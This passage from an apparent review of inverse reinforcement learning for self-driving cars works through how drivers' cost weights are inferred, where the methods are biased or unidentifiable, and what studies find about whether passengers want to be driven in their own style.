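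The shortcut introduces a bias. Small wobbles of the steering wheel or pedal almost always add squared jerk, so a person's average drive contains more of it than the best trajectory does. The full model includes these wobbles in its expected value. The shortcut leaves them out, so the learner's trajectory has less jerk than the person's driving, and the learner lowers the weight on jerk as though the driver did not mind the unsteadiness.

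Kuderer and colleagues recorded about eight minutes of driving per person on a US highway. The learning converged after about 30 iterations. When they compared two drivers with different styles, trajectories computed with each driver's weights reproduced that driver's acceleration and jerk. They also used the learned cost to control a car, but only in simulation.

Eight minutes is a small burden on the user, and the comparison shows that one set of features can be used to distinguish two people's driving. The comparison is weaker evidence about comfort, because the learner adjusts its weights to make the features match. Agreement on acceleration and jerk therefore mainly confirms that the features were flexible enough and that the optimisation worked. No rider judged the result, which Kuderer and colleagues left to future work. Whether drivers want to be driven in their own style is a separate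 question.

Gu, Dolan and Lee (2016), in *Human-like Planning of Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Vehicles*, learned individual styles for swerving and report that their planner could approximate a good variety of demonstrations. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits weights for small vehicles that travel in pairs. As safeguards, it adds a mild penalty to the fit and prevents any weight from falling below zero.

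That paper also tests the weights on pairs of drivers left out of the fit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is best, the movement the driver actually made ranked at 0.898 on average among the candidates. The model typically gave that movement a probability of about 3.5%, compared with 0.8% for a random guess. With all the weights set equal, the probability was about 2.3%. The fitted weights help predict what a driver will do next, but a good part of the improvement over chance comes from the choice of features.

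### The lane change in reverse

With a simple enough cost, the inverse problem has an exact solution. Suppose a driver cares only about integrated squared jerk and the duration $T$ of the lane change. Using the jerk of the quintic lane change, the cost is

$$C(T) = a\,\frac{720\,D^2}{T^5} + b\,T.$$

A quicker change raises the first term and a slower one raises the second. The best duration is where the derivative is zero:

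$$-\,a\,\frac{3600\,D^2}{T^6} + b = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{b}{a} = \frac{3600\,D^2}{T^6}.$$

For a lane 3.5 metres wide, a driver who takes four seconds has a ratio of about 10.8, and one who takes six seconds has about 0.95. The first driver weights time relative to jerk about 11 times as heavily as the second.

The learning loop reaches the same answer in steps. If both weights start at 1, the best lane change takes 5.94 seconds. It has 7.42 less squared jerk than the four-second driver's and lasts 1.94 seconds longer, so the update lowers the weight on jerk and raises the weight on time. With a step size of 0.02, the first update reduces the best duration to 5.75 seconds, and later updates keep reducing it until it reaches four.

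The sixth power makes the inferred ratio very sensitive to errors in the measured duration. A car following the quintic curve moves only three centimetres sideways in the first tenth of the manoeuvre, and the same distance in the last tenth. If the recording software misses both movements, it will log a four-second lane change as 3.2 seconds, and the inferred ratio will be almost four times too high. An error in the ratio has much less effect on the duration. A planner that uses double the correct ratio shortens the lane change by only 11%, from 4 seconds to 3.56. A planner using a learned reward can therefore imitate someone's driving well even if the reward gives a poor estimate of their trade-off.

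Fitting a single quintic curve to a lane change is another simplification. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues, 2016) cites experiments on Japanese motorways in which a single jerk-optimal movement did not fit human lane changes, and a two-stage model replaced it. When one quintic is fitted to such a manoeuvre, the mismatch between the curve and the driver's actual trajectory affects the inferred reward weights.

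### What the driving leaves undetermined

Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ affects the best duration, so perfectly consistent driving cannot reveal the overall size of $a$ and $b$. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that a person who always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much.

Inconsistent driving does determine the scale of the reward weights, but there are two ways to interpret that scale. Suppose a driver's lane changes average five seconds and typically vary by one second either way. If only duration varies, a bell-curve approximation of the maximum entropy model gives weights of about 0.30 for jerk and 0.83 for time. If a second driver's lane changes have the same average but vary by only half a second, both weights are four times as large. The second driver may care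 more about both jerk and time, or may control the car more precisely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour in models of this kind depends on the reward divided by the level of noise, so observation alone cannot separate the two.

Sometimes a person's driving doesn't determine even the ratios between the weights. In the motorway example, every extra second in the lane brings the car five metres closer to the lorry. If the driver's penalty for each lost metre is $c$, the coefficient on $T$ becomes $b + 5c$. An impatient driver and a nervous one would then make exactly the same four-second lane change. On an empty road, the impatient driver would still take four seconds, but the nervous one would take longer. If the nervous driver took six seconds there, the difference between the ratios inferred from the two roads would put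 $c$ at about twice the weight on jerk.

The ten encounters with the lorry have the same problem. Weights of 1 on harshness, 3.25 on closeness and 1.02 on lost time reproduce the 70%, 20% and 10% almost exactly, but so do weights of 0.5, 2.25 and 0.71. A manoeuvre that adds four points of harshness to remove one point of closeness is worthwhile under the second set of weights but not under the first.

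Cao and colleagues prove how much about a reward can remain undetermined when it may take any value in any situation. With $n$ situations and $k$ possible actions in each, the reward contains $nk$ unknown numbers, but the action probabilities provide only $n(k-1)$. Whatever future value one assumes for each situation, some reward fits the behaviour perfectly. Observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant that affects no decision.

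*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways the reward can still vary without changing a noisy decision-maker's behaviour. One is potential shaping, which gives a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when the person leaves. The other moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour doesn't determine the reward in situations the person has no chance of reaching. Restricting the reward to nine features removes much of this ambiguity, but it assumes that the driver cares about no others, and the weights will be misleading if that assumption is wrong.

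Sharifzadeh and colleagues' experiment on a simulated motorway shows both effects on a small scale. They learned a reward from 90 demonstrations, with a separate weight for each range of distances a sensor could report. Distances that no sensor reported during the demonstrations received a weight of zero, which looks like indifference but reflects a lack of data. One side sensor received its highest weight at the shortest distance because the demonstrator had driven in the lane beside the wall. Sharifzadeh and colleagues call this the expert's preference, but it could equally be a habit, since either would produce the same recordings.

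Limited skill causes a similar confusion. A driver who notices slow traffic late will brake late, and an algorithm that assumes good foresight will infer that the driver does not mind being close to the car ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) tries to separate foresight from preference by modelling both how far ahead a person plans and what they want. It uses data from 47 people who overtook cars on a simulated three-lane road, and considers planning depths between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. All participants played for points under the same scoring rule, so differences in their driving need not come from differences in preference. Drivers on real roads are not given a scoring rule, which makes the separation harder to check.

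### Why the weights can shrink to zero

Kuderer's shortcut has a further weakness when no single set of weights explains all the data. The following derivation is the author's own and does not come from Kuderer and colleagues. Let $f^*(w)$ be the features of the cheapest trajectory under the weights $w$, and $\tilde f$ the driver's averages. Each update moves the weights in the direction $f^*(w) - \tilde f$. Whether this makes the list of weights larger or smaller overall depends, for small steps, on the sign of

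$$w\cdot\big(f^*(w) - \tilde f\big) = C_w(\text{cheapest trajectory}) - C_w(\text{driver's average}).$$

If the planner could have produced the driver's trajectories, this difference cannot be positive, because no trajectory has a lower cost than the optimal one. It is zero only if all the driver's trajectories were optimal under $w$. If only all-zero weights achieve that, every sufficiently small step reduces the sum of the squared weights, and the process can stop only when all the weights are zero. Every trajectory then has zero cost and is therefore optimal. Ziebart and colleagues mention this all-zero solution as one of the degenerate answers to the original IRL problem.

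The collapse happens if a driver makes half her lane changes in four seconds and half in six under the same recorded conditions. Her average duration is 5 seconds and her average integrated squared jerk is 4.87, but a five-second lane change has an integrated squared jerk of only 2.82. If the weights start at 1 for jerk and 2.82 for time, the optimal lane change takes five seconds. Its duration matches her average but its jerk is too low, so the update reduces the weight on jerk. The optimal lane change is now shorter than five seconds, so the next update reduces the weight on time as well. As both weights continue towards zero, the ratio of the time weight to the jerk weight settles near 5.3, which corresponds to a lane change of 4.5 seconds.

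Fixing the scale prevents the collapse, but the result depends on which weight is fixed. From the same recordings, fixing the weight on jerk at 1 gives a five-second change and a ratio of 2.8, while fixing the weight on time at 1 gives about 4.5 seconds and a ratio of 5.4. Stopping after a few dozen steps also keeps the weights away from zero, but the result then depends on the starting point. *SocialTraj* (2025) avoids the problem by learning a single angle, which has no overall size that could shrink and represents how a driver balances their own interests against those of others.

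The full maximum entropy model does not collapse in this way. With all weights at zero, every trajectory would be equally likely, including violent ones, and the expected jerk would be far above the driver's, so the update would raise the weight on jerk again. Levine and Koltun's approximation retains this protection. Their log probability of a demonstration is

$$\tfrac12\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log|-H| - \tfrac d2 \log 2\pi,$$

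where $g$ is the slope of the reward at the demonstrated trajectory, $H$ is its curvature and $d$ is the number of control inputs. The first term penalises demonstrations that are far from a peak of the reward, and smaller weights reduce that penalty. The second term favours a steep peak and falls without limit as the weights approach zero, which stops them from vanishing.

For the driver who alternates between four- and six-second lane changes, the bell-curve estimate above gives weights of 0.30 and 0.83 and treats her variation as noise. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) offers another interpretation: drivers always choose optimally and only appear random because the observer cannot see everything they respond to. She may take four seconds when a car is approaching from behind in the overtaking lane and six when the lane is clear. If the features leave out the car behind,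 a planner with the fitted weights will take five seconds for every lane change, which she never does.

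## Fitting rewards to recorded traffic

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain many more drivers than researchers could invite to give demonstrations, but each driver may appear for only a few seconds. Fitting a reward to thousands of such scenes requires a cheap way to compute expected features. One common solution is to have a program generate a limited number of candidate trajectories for each scene and to treat the driver as having chosen from that list. With candidates $\tau_1$ to $\tau_K$, the maximum entropy rule becomes

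$$p(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{-C(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-C(\tau_j)}}.$$

The denominator is now a sum of $K$ terms instead of an intractable integral over every movement the car could make. The learner still compares the driver's features with the expected ones, but takes the expectation over only the candidates. A candidate's features do not depend on the weights, so the program can compute them once, and each later update needs only arithmetic on the stored values.

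### How the candidate list affects the result

The calm driver in the lane-change example has a weight of 1 on squared jerk and 0.945 on time, so the ideal lane change takes six seconds. Suppose the program offers lane changes of four, five and six seconds, and multiplies their costs by 0.2 to represent a driver who is not very consistent.

| Candidate | Cost times 0.2 | Probability, each listed once | Probability, six seconds listed twice |
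|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 2.48 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 seconds | 1.51 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 6 seconds | 1.36 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Listing the six-second change twice raises its probability from 0.46 to 0.63, although nothing about the driver has changed.

The error distorts the learned weights. Suppose the driver's real choices follow the first column of probabilities. With the duplicate in the list, the learner can reproduce those shares only by making each copy of the six-second change less attractive. The ratio of the time weight to the jerk weight rises from 0.945 to 3.16, and the ideal lane change under the learned cost function takes 4.9 seconds. A planner that minimizes this cost over the three candidates would choose a five-second change for this driver.

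Real programs rarely produce exact copies, but they can produce many similar trajectories in one region and few in another. Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the space of feature values into equal bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. In the example, both copies would fall into the same bin, and the correction would restore the original probabilities. The result still depends on the choice and scaling of the features, because these determine how similar two trajectories are considered to be.

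Missing candidates cause a different problem. If a driver always changes lanes in three and a half seconds but the candidates take four, five and six seconds, no mixture of them can match the driver's average. The learner would raise the weight on time and lower the weight on jerk indefinitely. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights, which can stop this, but the learned weights then depend partly on the penalty's strength.

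### Learning from roundabouts

Wu and colleagues tested the approach on recordings of two American roundabouts from the INTERACTION data set. The first provided the trajectories of 113 cars that crossed without interacting with anyone else. They used 80 of these for learning and 33 for testing. The second provided 233 pairs of cars in which one merged while the other was already in the roundabout. They used 150 of these pairs for learning and 83 for testing.

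Their program generates candidates in three steps. It first finds collision-free paths by treating each path as an elastic band that obstacles push away and the lane centre attracts. A steering controller then smooths the paths so that a car could follow them. Finally, the program computes the fastest speed profile that the physical limits allow and adds variations around it. When two cars meet, it does this separately for yielding and for going first.

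Wu and colleagues justify the speed step by assuming that people tend to drive in a time-optimal way. The step keeps the list of candidates short, but it also affects which styles the method can learn. The list may contain few candidates that resemble the driving of someone who prefers to go slowly, and the method cannot distinguish that preference from a gap in the list.

The cost for cars crossing alone has the four features described earlier: speed deviation, longitudinal and lateral acceleration, and longitudinal jerk. Merging adds the predicted distance between the cars and a feature that compares how far each car is from the point where their paths cross. If one car is 20 metres from that point and the other 22, this second feature is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, whereas at 20 and 30 metres it is nearly zero. The feature can therefore detect a conflict between cars that are still far apart.

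Wu and colleagues compared their method with Kuderer's shortcut, Levine and Koltun's bell-curve approximation, and guided cost learning, which uses neural networks instead of hand-made features. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and recorded trajectories. "New" means a road layout absent from the training data.

| Method | Alone, familiar | Alone, new | Merging, familiar | Merging, new | Learning time, alone / merging (minutes) |
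|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 / 5 |
| Kuderer's shortcut | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1,800 / 1,260 |
| Bell-curve approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 / 90 |
| Neural networks | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 / 30 |

The gain in speed is the clearest result. Kuderer's shortcut solves a new optimisation problem at every update, while the candidates for the whole training set take about a minute to generate and then stay fixed. For cars crossing alone on the familiar road, the gain in accuracy over the bell-curve approximation is small, at two centimetres. The neural networks had very little training data, as Wu and colleagues point out, so their poor result is weak evidence of how networks trained on large data sets would perform.

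Wu and colleagues also measured how likely each learned reward made the recorded trajectory. The reward from their own method gave the highest likelihood in all 33 tests with cars crossing alone, and in 63 of the 76 merging tests for which they report a winner. This measure probably favours their method, because they computed the likelihoods over candidate trajectories from their own program.

Evening out the candidates reduced the average distance from 0.26 to 0.21 metres for cars crossing alone. For merging cars, it made the recorded trajectories more likely but slightly increased the distance, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres, so explaining drivers' choices among the candidates better does not always produce a closer single prediction.

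### Which costs explain human driving

The learned weights are harder to interpret than the distances. For cars crossing alone, the weight on lateral acceleration was 0.001, compared with 1 for longitudinal acceleration. Both features had been scaled to their largest values in the data, so the strongest cornering was penalized a thousandth as much as the strongest braking or acceleration. Taken literally, this means that drivers in a roundabout hardly mind lateral acceleration, yet De Winkel's participants tolerated less acceleration sideways than forwards. The roundabout weights would give a planner almost no incentive to slow down for a bend to keep its passengers comfortable.

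The weight on jerk also fell from 0.363 for cars crossing alone to 0.007 for merging cars. Wu and colleagues interpret this as drivers paying less attention to jerk and more to the other car. It could also mean that the features omit something that makes people brake or accelerate abruptly when they merge. For merging cars, the learned reward reproduced jerk less accurately than any other feature, with a relative error of 0.54.

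Naumann, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied the choice of cost function itself in *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*. Naumann describes the aim as finding out how well a learned cost can reproduce demonstrated motorway driving. Explaining and imitating are different standards. A cost function imitates a driver if the planner's trajectory is close to the driver's. To explain the driver, it has to contain the considerations that led to the choice, and should therefore still work when the road or the traffic changes. Even a large error in the weights can leave a lane change almost unaltered, so good imitation is weak evidence that a cost function explains the driver.

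*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a courtesy term to a cost function to measure the inconvenience that a manoeuvre causes another driver. The researchers fitted the function to 100 left lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, with and without this term, and tested both versions on 53 others. The version with the courtesy term reproduced the recorded driving better. This supports the idea that drivers take others into account, though a feature can also improve predictions because it correlates with something else, such as a driver's wish not to be hit from behind.

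Another test is to try a finished model on new data. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a model learned by IRL, replicated from an earlier controller that plans around other drivers' responses, and found that it did not generalise to real traffic. The paper distinguishes tactical behaviour, the choice of manoeuvre, from operational behaviour, how the driver carries it out, including the safety margins. On the motorway, overtaking the lorry or staying behind it is a tactical choice, and taking four or six seconds is an operational one. A model can predict tactical behaviour well but operational behaviour badly, and riders can feel the difference.

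All these methods can also fail because the recordings mix different people. Wu and colleagues assume that everyone in the data shares roughly the same reward, and describe the result as an average. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead learn a distribution of cost functions. They report that it represents varied driving better than a single cost function, and that the styles it extracts match how participants in a user study interpreted the driving.

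### Weights that depend on the situation

A single driver's priorities may also change from moment to moment. Keeping to the middle of the lane matters on a straight road, for example, but many drivers cut bends slightly. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise published rewards for ignoring such context, including the weather and whether the car is in a city or on a motorway.

In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to choose the weights for Volkswagen's planner. In every planning cycle, the network receives 15 features and eight steering and acceleration values for each sampled trajectory, and outputs 15 weights for the next cycle. The program averages the most recent sets of weights to avoid abrupt changes. The planner still computes a weighted sum, so an engineer can look up which weights it was using when the car behaved oddly.

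The network learns by the same comparison as before. If $\Theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the slope of the log probability $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta} = \big(\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \tilde f\big)\cdot\frac{\partial w}{\partial \Theta}.$$

The first factor gives the direction to move each weight to bring the planner's driving closer to the human driver's. The second converts these directions into changes to the network. Because the planner samples its trajectories before training begins, the learner does not have to replan after each change.

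The researchers used three drives through the centre of Hamburg and divided the route into sharp bends, stops with turns at traffic lights, stops without turns, and plain lane following. They compared the network with two alternatives. One used fixed weights learned separately for each type of situation, so someone had to identify the situation in advance. The other clustered the demonstrations automatically and mixed the clusters' weights while driving.

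On the bends and the stops with turns, the network's best trajectory was on average 21% closer to the human driver's than the trajectory from the clustered rewards. Compared with the trajectory from the situation-specific weights, it was 13% closer on the stops without turns and about as close on the bends and the stops with turns. On plain lane following, it did worse than both alternatives. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to weights that varied too much when the situation was simple. This could matter for comfort, because a car whose weights keep changing on a straight road may make small corrections for no reason a passenger can see. Nobody rode in the car to test this.

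The experiment also ran with the prediction of other road users' intentions switched off. The network therefore learned how the driver responded to the road and traffic lights, but much less about how the driver responded to other road users.

Rosbach's doctoral thesis, which covers this line of work, describes the aim as aligning the planner with the preferences of human drivers. The experiment instead measured the distance between the planner's driving and theirs. A situation-dependent reward makes the difference between what drivers do and what they prefer harder to notice, because a network that can change 15 weights several times a minute can reproduce a driver's habits, including late braking, without showing which of them the driver would want to keep.

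### Costs that account for other drivers' reactions

Whether a lane change is comfortable or safe depends on how the car behind responds to it. Huang and colleagues therefore predict the surrounding traffic separately for each candidate trajectory. A neural network takes the trajectory, the map and the recent movements of up to ten other road users, and outputs three possible futures with their probabilities. In one scene, at a junction without signals, the network predicts that another driver will go first if the car plans to stop, and will give way if the car plans to drive on.

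A linear cost then scores each candidate on speed, peak acceleration, peak jerk, peak lateral acceleration, headway, sideways distance and predicted collisions. Using peaks fits de Winkel's finding that they predict discomfort better than averages do. Dividing them by fixed constants, such as 5 m/s² for acceleration, prevents a single violent recording from rescaling the others. The headway penalty is $e^{-h^2}$, which gives 0.035 at the 1.83 seconds of the quick lane change and 0.105 at the 1.5 seconds of the slow one. The learned weight on this penalty can show whether a driver minds the smaller gap.

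Huang and colleagues learned the weights from about 10,500 samples of urban driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, treating the candidate that ended closest to the recorded position as the driver's choice. They used only the tracks of the recording vehicle, which the dataset labels as the self-driving car, because these tracks contain no aggressive or unsafe driving. They describe this driving as human, but Waymo's software may have done some of it. Using only these tracks also removes much of the variation in style that a personal reward would need to explain.

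They tested the planner on 2,246 other scenes. The distance in the table is the gap between the planned and recorded positions after five seconds.

| Method | Final distance (m) | Correct speed decision | Correct lane decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear cost | 2.78 | 95.4% | 90.1% |
| Neural network that scores candidates | 2.91 | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| Neural network that outputs speed and lane directly | 5.66 | 91.1% | 85.6% |
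| Hand-written rules | 7.59 | 75.2% | 75.6% |

The distance for the learned cost is the smallest among its three most probable candidates. The last two methods produce only one trajectory per scene, so the comparison with them is uneven. The comparison with the scoring network is fairer, and it suggests that seven readable weights perform almost as well as a network once the candidates and predictions are available. Learned weights also did better than weights an expert tuned by hand.

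Planning with conditional predictions, which account for how other vehicles react to the car's plan, was also more accurate than planning with ordinary predictions, and about as accurate as planning with the vehicles' actual future movements. Some error remained even with the actual movements. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the coarse candidates and to a linear cost that cannot fully capture how drivers evaluate their options. A recording contains only one outcome per scene, so nobody can check how the other driver would have responded to plans the car did not carry out. For some unusual plans, the network predicted that the other vehicles would not react and would collide with the car.

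These studies are from 2018 to 2022, and many developers have since moved to neural planners that they can fine-tune towards a style. Some researchers still learn explicit weights or similarly compact rewards, as in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) and *SocialTraj* (2025). Designers can also adjust explicit weights when a passenger asks for a different ride.

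### What likeness to humans measures

Most of these results are distances to a recorded trajectory. Huang and colleagues define human likeness this way. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also infers rewards for individual drivers, uses a similar score.

Such a score can overlook differences that passengers feel. If the four-second and six-second lane changes start at the same moment and the same forward speed, the two cars are only 12 centimetres apart after five seconds, far less than the best planner's average miss of 2.78 metres in the table. Yet the quicker change would rate as bad by de Winkel's thresholds, and the slower one as good. The score can also penalise differences that passengers hardly feel. A car that drives as smoothly as the recorded one but one metre per second slower is five metres behind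 it after five seconds.

The tests also kept small errors from accumulating. Rosbach and colleagues moved the simulated car back to the human driver's recorded position after every planning cycle, and Huang and colleagues scored each plan without carrying it out. A passenger experiences the whole sequence of plans, including any hesitation when one replaces another.

Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring comfort by also comparing the acceleration and jerk of the predicted and recorded trajectories. But the target is still what the driver did, so the human-like braking that Bellem's participants liked least would have scored well on all of these measures.

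## Whether people like to be driven the way they drive

Methods that learn from demonstrations have to assume that the recorded driving is desirable, as Menner, Berntorp and colleagues acknowledge in *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (2020). But driving that suits someone at the wheel may not suit them as a passenger, when they no longer know when the car is about to brake and can't change its course.

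### Riding in a recording of oneself

Basu, Yang and colleagues, in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), tested whether people like to be driven the way they drive. The 15 participants were students, 12 of them between 18 and 24. The simulator had a projection screen and a table with a steering wheel and pedals, and it did not reproduce the car's motion. In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down or turning at a junction.

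The participants came back on a later date as passengers. The researchers combined six of the tasks into four, and the car performed each in four styles. One was the participant's own driving from the first session, and another was a different participant's. The researchers had recorded the other two themselves, one aggressive and one defensive.

In pilot runs, some participants recognised their own driving, for example because they remembered braking too early on a stiff pedal. To prevent this, the researchers changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, rearranged the tasks, smoothed out some of the sideways wobble and presented the styles in random order. They also avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout. For each task, participants rated all four rides on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

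To compare the rides, Basu and colleagues gave each one a defensiveness score, an average of features such as distance and time headway to the car ahead, braking distance before a junction, and speed in turns, all put on a common scale. Thirteen of the 15 participants scored between the aggressive car and the defensive one.

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive. On each task, between 80% and 93% of participants gave their highest preference rating to the ride they thought was closest to their own driving. The defensiveness scores of the ride they preferred and the ride they thought was closest to their own had a correlation of .86. But between 46% and 67% of participants per task were wrong about which ride was theirs, and the correlation between participants' perceived and actual driving styles was only .40. On average, the rides participants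 liked best were more defensive than their own driving (p = .012).

### How firm the result is

The p value is less reliable than it looks because the test treats about 60 data points from 15 people as independent. Each person contributed one point per task, and more when they had tied favourites. If a person's answers resemble each other across tasks, they carry less information than answers from different people. By a rough calculation, a correlation of about 0.15 among a person's four differences would raise the p value above 5%.

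Nine of the 15 participants preferred another ride on at least one task, which implies that the other six rated their own ride highest, alone or tied, on all four. Someone who picked a ride at random for each task would choose their own every time only once in 256 attempts. Participants also recognised their own ride somewhat better than chance, even though the researchers tried to prevent it. A random guess among four rides would be wrong 75% of the time.

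The preference for defensive driving also varied by task. It was significant on two of the four tasks: a lane change with a fast car approaching in the other lane, and a stop at a traffic light followed by a left turn. On a simpler lane change, the average favourite was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Several participants had left more room than the defensive car did but still chose the defensive car. One of them complained that a ride left more space than they would have, without realising that it was their own driving.

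The result of that task depends heavily on which rides are offered. For example, a study might offer a driver who changes lanes in four seconds rides with lane changes of three seconds (aggressive), four seconds (her own) and six seconds (defensive). As a passenger, she weighs squared jerk against time with the same kind of cost function as before, but her ideal duration may be longer than when she drives. The table gives her cost for each ride for ideal durations of 4.5 and 5 seconds, with the weight on jerk fixed at 1.

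| Ride offered | Cost, ideal of 4.5 seconds | Cost, ideal of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 52.2 | 44.8 |
| 4 seconds (her own) | **29.9** | 19.9 |
| 6 seconds | 33.0 | **18.1** |

If her ideal is five seconds, she picks the six-second ride, and the study records a preference two seconds slower than her own driving, although the true difference is one second. If her ideal is 4.5 seconds, she picks her own ride, and the study records that she likes to be driven the way she drives. Her choice switches at an ideal of about 4.8 seconds, so a small difference between two groups of participants could lead two studies to opposite main findings.

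Even the one-second gap makes a large difference to a learned reward. Her own driving implies a ratio of time weight to jerk weight of 10.8, compared with 2.8 for a passenger who wants five seconds.

The simulator may also have contributed to the result. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people drove too fast and accelerated too hard in simulators that do not move. If Basu's participants did the same, those who preferred a calmer style could have been choosing the way they drive on a real road. The participants' most common rating of how closely the simulator resembled their daily driving was +1 on a scale from −3 to +3.

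The correlation of .86 also has more than one explanation. Participants may have preferred rides that matched how they think they drive. But they rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so they may instead have concluded that a ride they enjoyed was in their own style. In either case, as Basu and colleagues point out, a car that drives in the preferred style will probably feel familiar, but only the first explanation would justify asking people how they drive and building a car to match.

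### Studies that found a preference for one's own style

*Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016), a study at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, found instead that most of its drivers preferred their own style or a similar one. *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same pair of experiments.

In a moving simulator, drivers overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane motorway. Käthner and Griesche report 41 drivers for this phase in their presentation but 43 in their abstract. The left lane was either free or had a car approaching at 140 or 160 km/h. Each driver overtook 25 times in each of the three situations. An algorithm then picked a typical manoeuvre for each driver and sorted the drivers into four styles per situation.

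About three months later, 35 of the drivers returned to be driven. They experienced three overtaking manoeuvres in a row, each about 40 seconds long, and named the best and the worst. Over the session, each style came up six times, so its score for one person was

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times named best} - \text{times named worst}}{6}.$$

Drivers' own style scored positively in all three situations, though by varying amounts. In each situation, the style with more sideways acceleration and less distance to other cars scored significantly worse than the others. Drivers who drove that way themselves preferred larger distances and gentler movements as passengers. The result for these drivers agrees with Basu's.

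Käthner and Griesche also asked whether adapting to the driver is worthwhile. They compared a default style, the one with the best average score in each situation, with a style predicted for each person from their manual driving.

| Left lane | Default style | Style predicted for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Car approaching at 140 km/h | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Car approaching at 160 km/h | 0.23 | 0.48 |

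When the lane was free, a good default style was almost as popular as the adapted style. When a fast car was coming up behind, people disagreed more about what to do, and the adapted style scored about twice as high as the default. These gains may be overstated, because the prediction rule was fit to the same participants' driving and preferences, and the presentation reports no test on other drivers.

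Ma and Zhang, in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles* (2021), also report that people favour a car that drives the way they do. They used a questionnaire on aggressive driving to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, and left out the moderate ones. Each person rode in only one car, aggressive or defensive, on a desktop simulator with a 27-inch screen. The aggressive car averaged about 23 m/s where the limit was 20 m/s, and the defensive car kept to the limit. Ratings afterwards ran from 0 to 8.

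| | Aggressive car | Defensive car |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, aggressive drivers | 6.50 | 5.75 |
| Comfort, defensive drivers | 4.00 | 6.63 |
| Preference, aggressive drivers | 6.38 | 5.50 |
| Preference, defensive drivers | 4.13 | 6.00 |

On average, both groups rated the car that matched their own driving style as more comfortable, but the preference is clear only among defensive drivers. Aggressive drivers rated the aggressive car 0.75 points more comfortable than the defensive one, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 0.86). Each average comes from eight people.

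No one in this experiment rode in a replay of their own driving, and the questionnaire measures how people think they drive. If Basu and colleagues are right that people tend to prefer the style they think is their own, a study that sorts people by questionnaire should find that preference even when a study that replays their actual driving does not.

### Studies that found a preference for calmer driving

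*The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues, 2016) tested driving styles on real roads using a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a human driver plays the part of the automated system. Assertive and defensive drivers experienced three styles: defensive, assertive, and one modelled on light rail. Overall, participants preferred the defensive style, and assertive drivers did not necessarily prefer to be driven the way they drive.

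Haselberger and colleagues tested this question on rural roads in a motion simulator. Participants experienced four driving styles, including an imitation of their own, in two weather conditions. They preferred a more passive style, and the researchers could not confirm that people like to be driven by an imitation of themselves. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. They were presumably among those most sensitive to rough driving, so their absence probably did not create the preference for a calmer ride.

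Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) describes Craig and Nojoumian's survey of 352 people. Respondents answered the same questions about speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking for how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they do. Respondents who at least somewhat trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars gave similar answers for themselves and the car.

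This is hard to reconcile with Basu's correlation, because the survey also measured perceived style and most people still wanted a different one. One possible reason is that respondents had to imagine the ride. Someone who doubts the technology may ask for a wide safety margin in a survey, then find the same margin excessive when riding in a car that drives competently.

Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022) likewise found in a simulator that trust and the traffic situation help predict which style people prefer (*Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*). Trust can also change with experience, so a preference recorded on someone's first ride may not last.

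### A motorway study and a question of age

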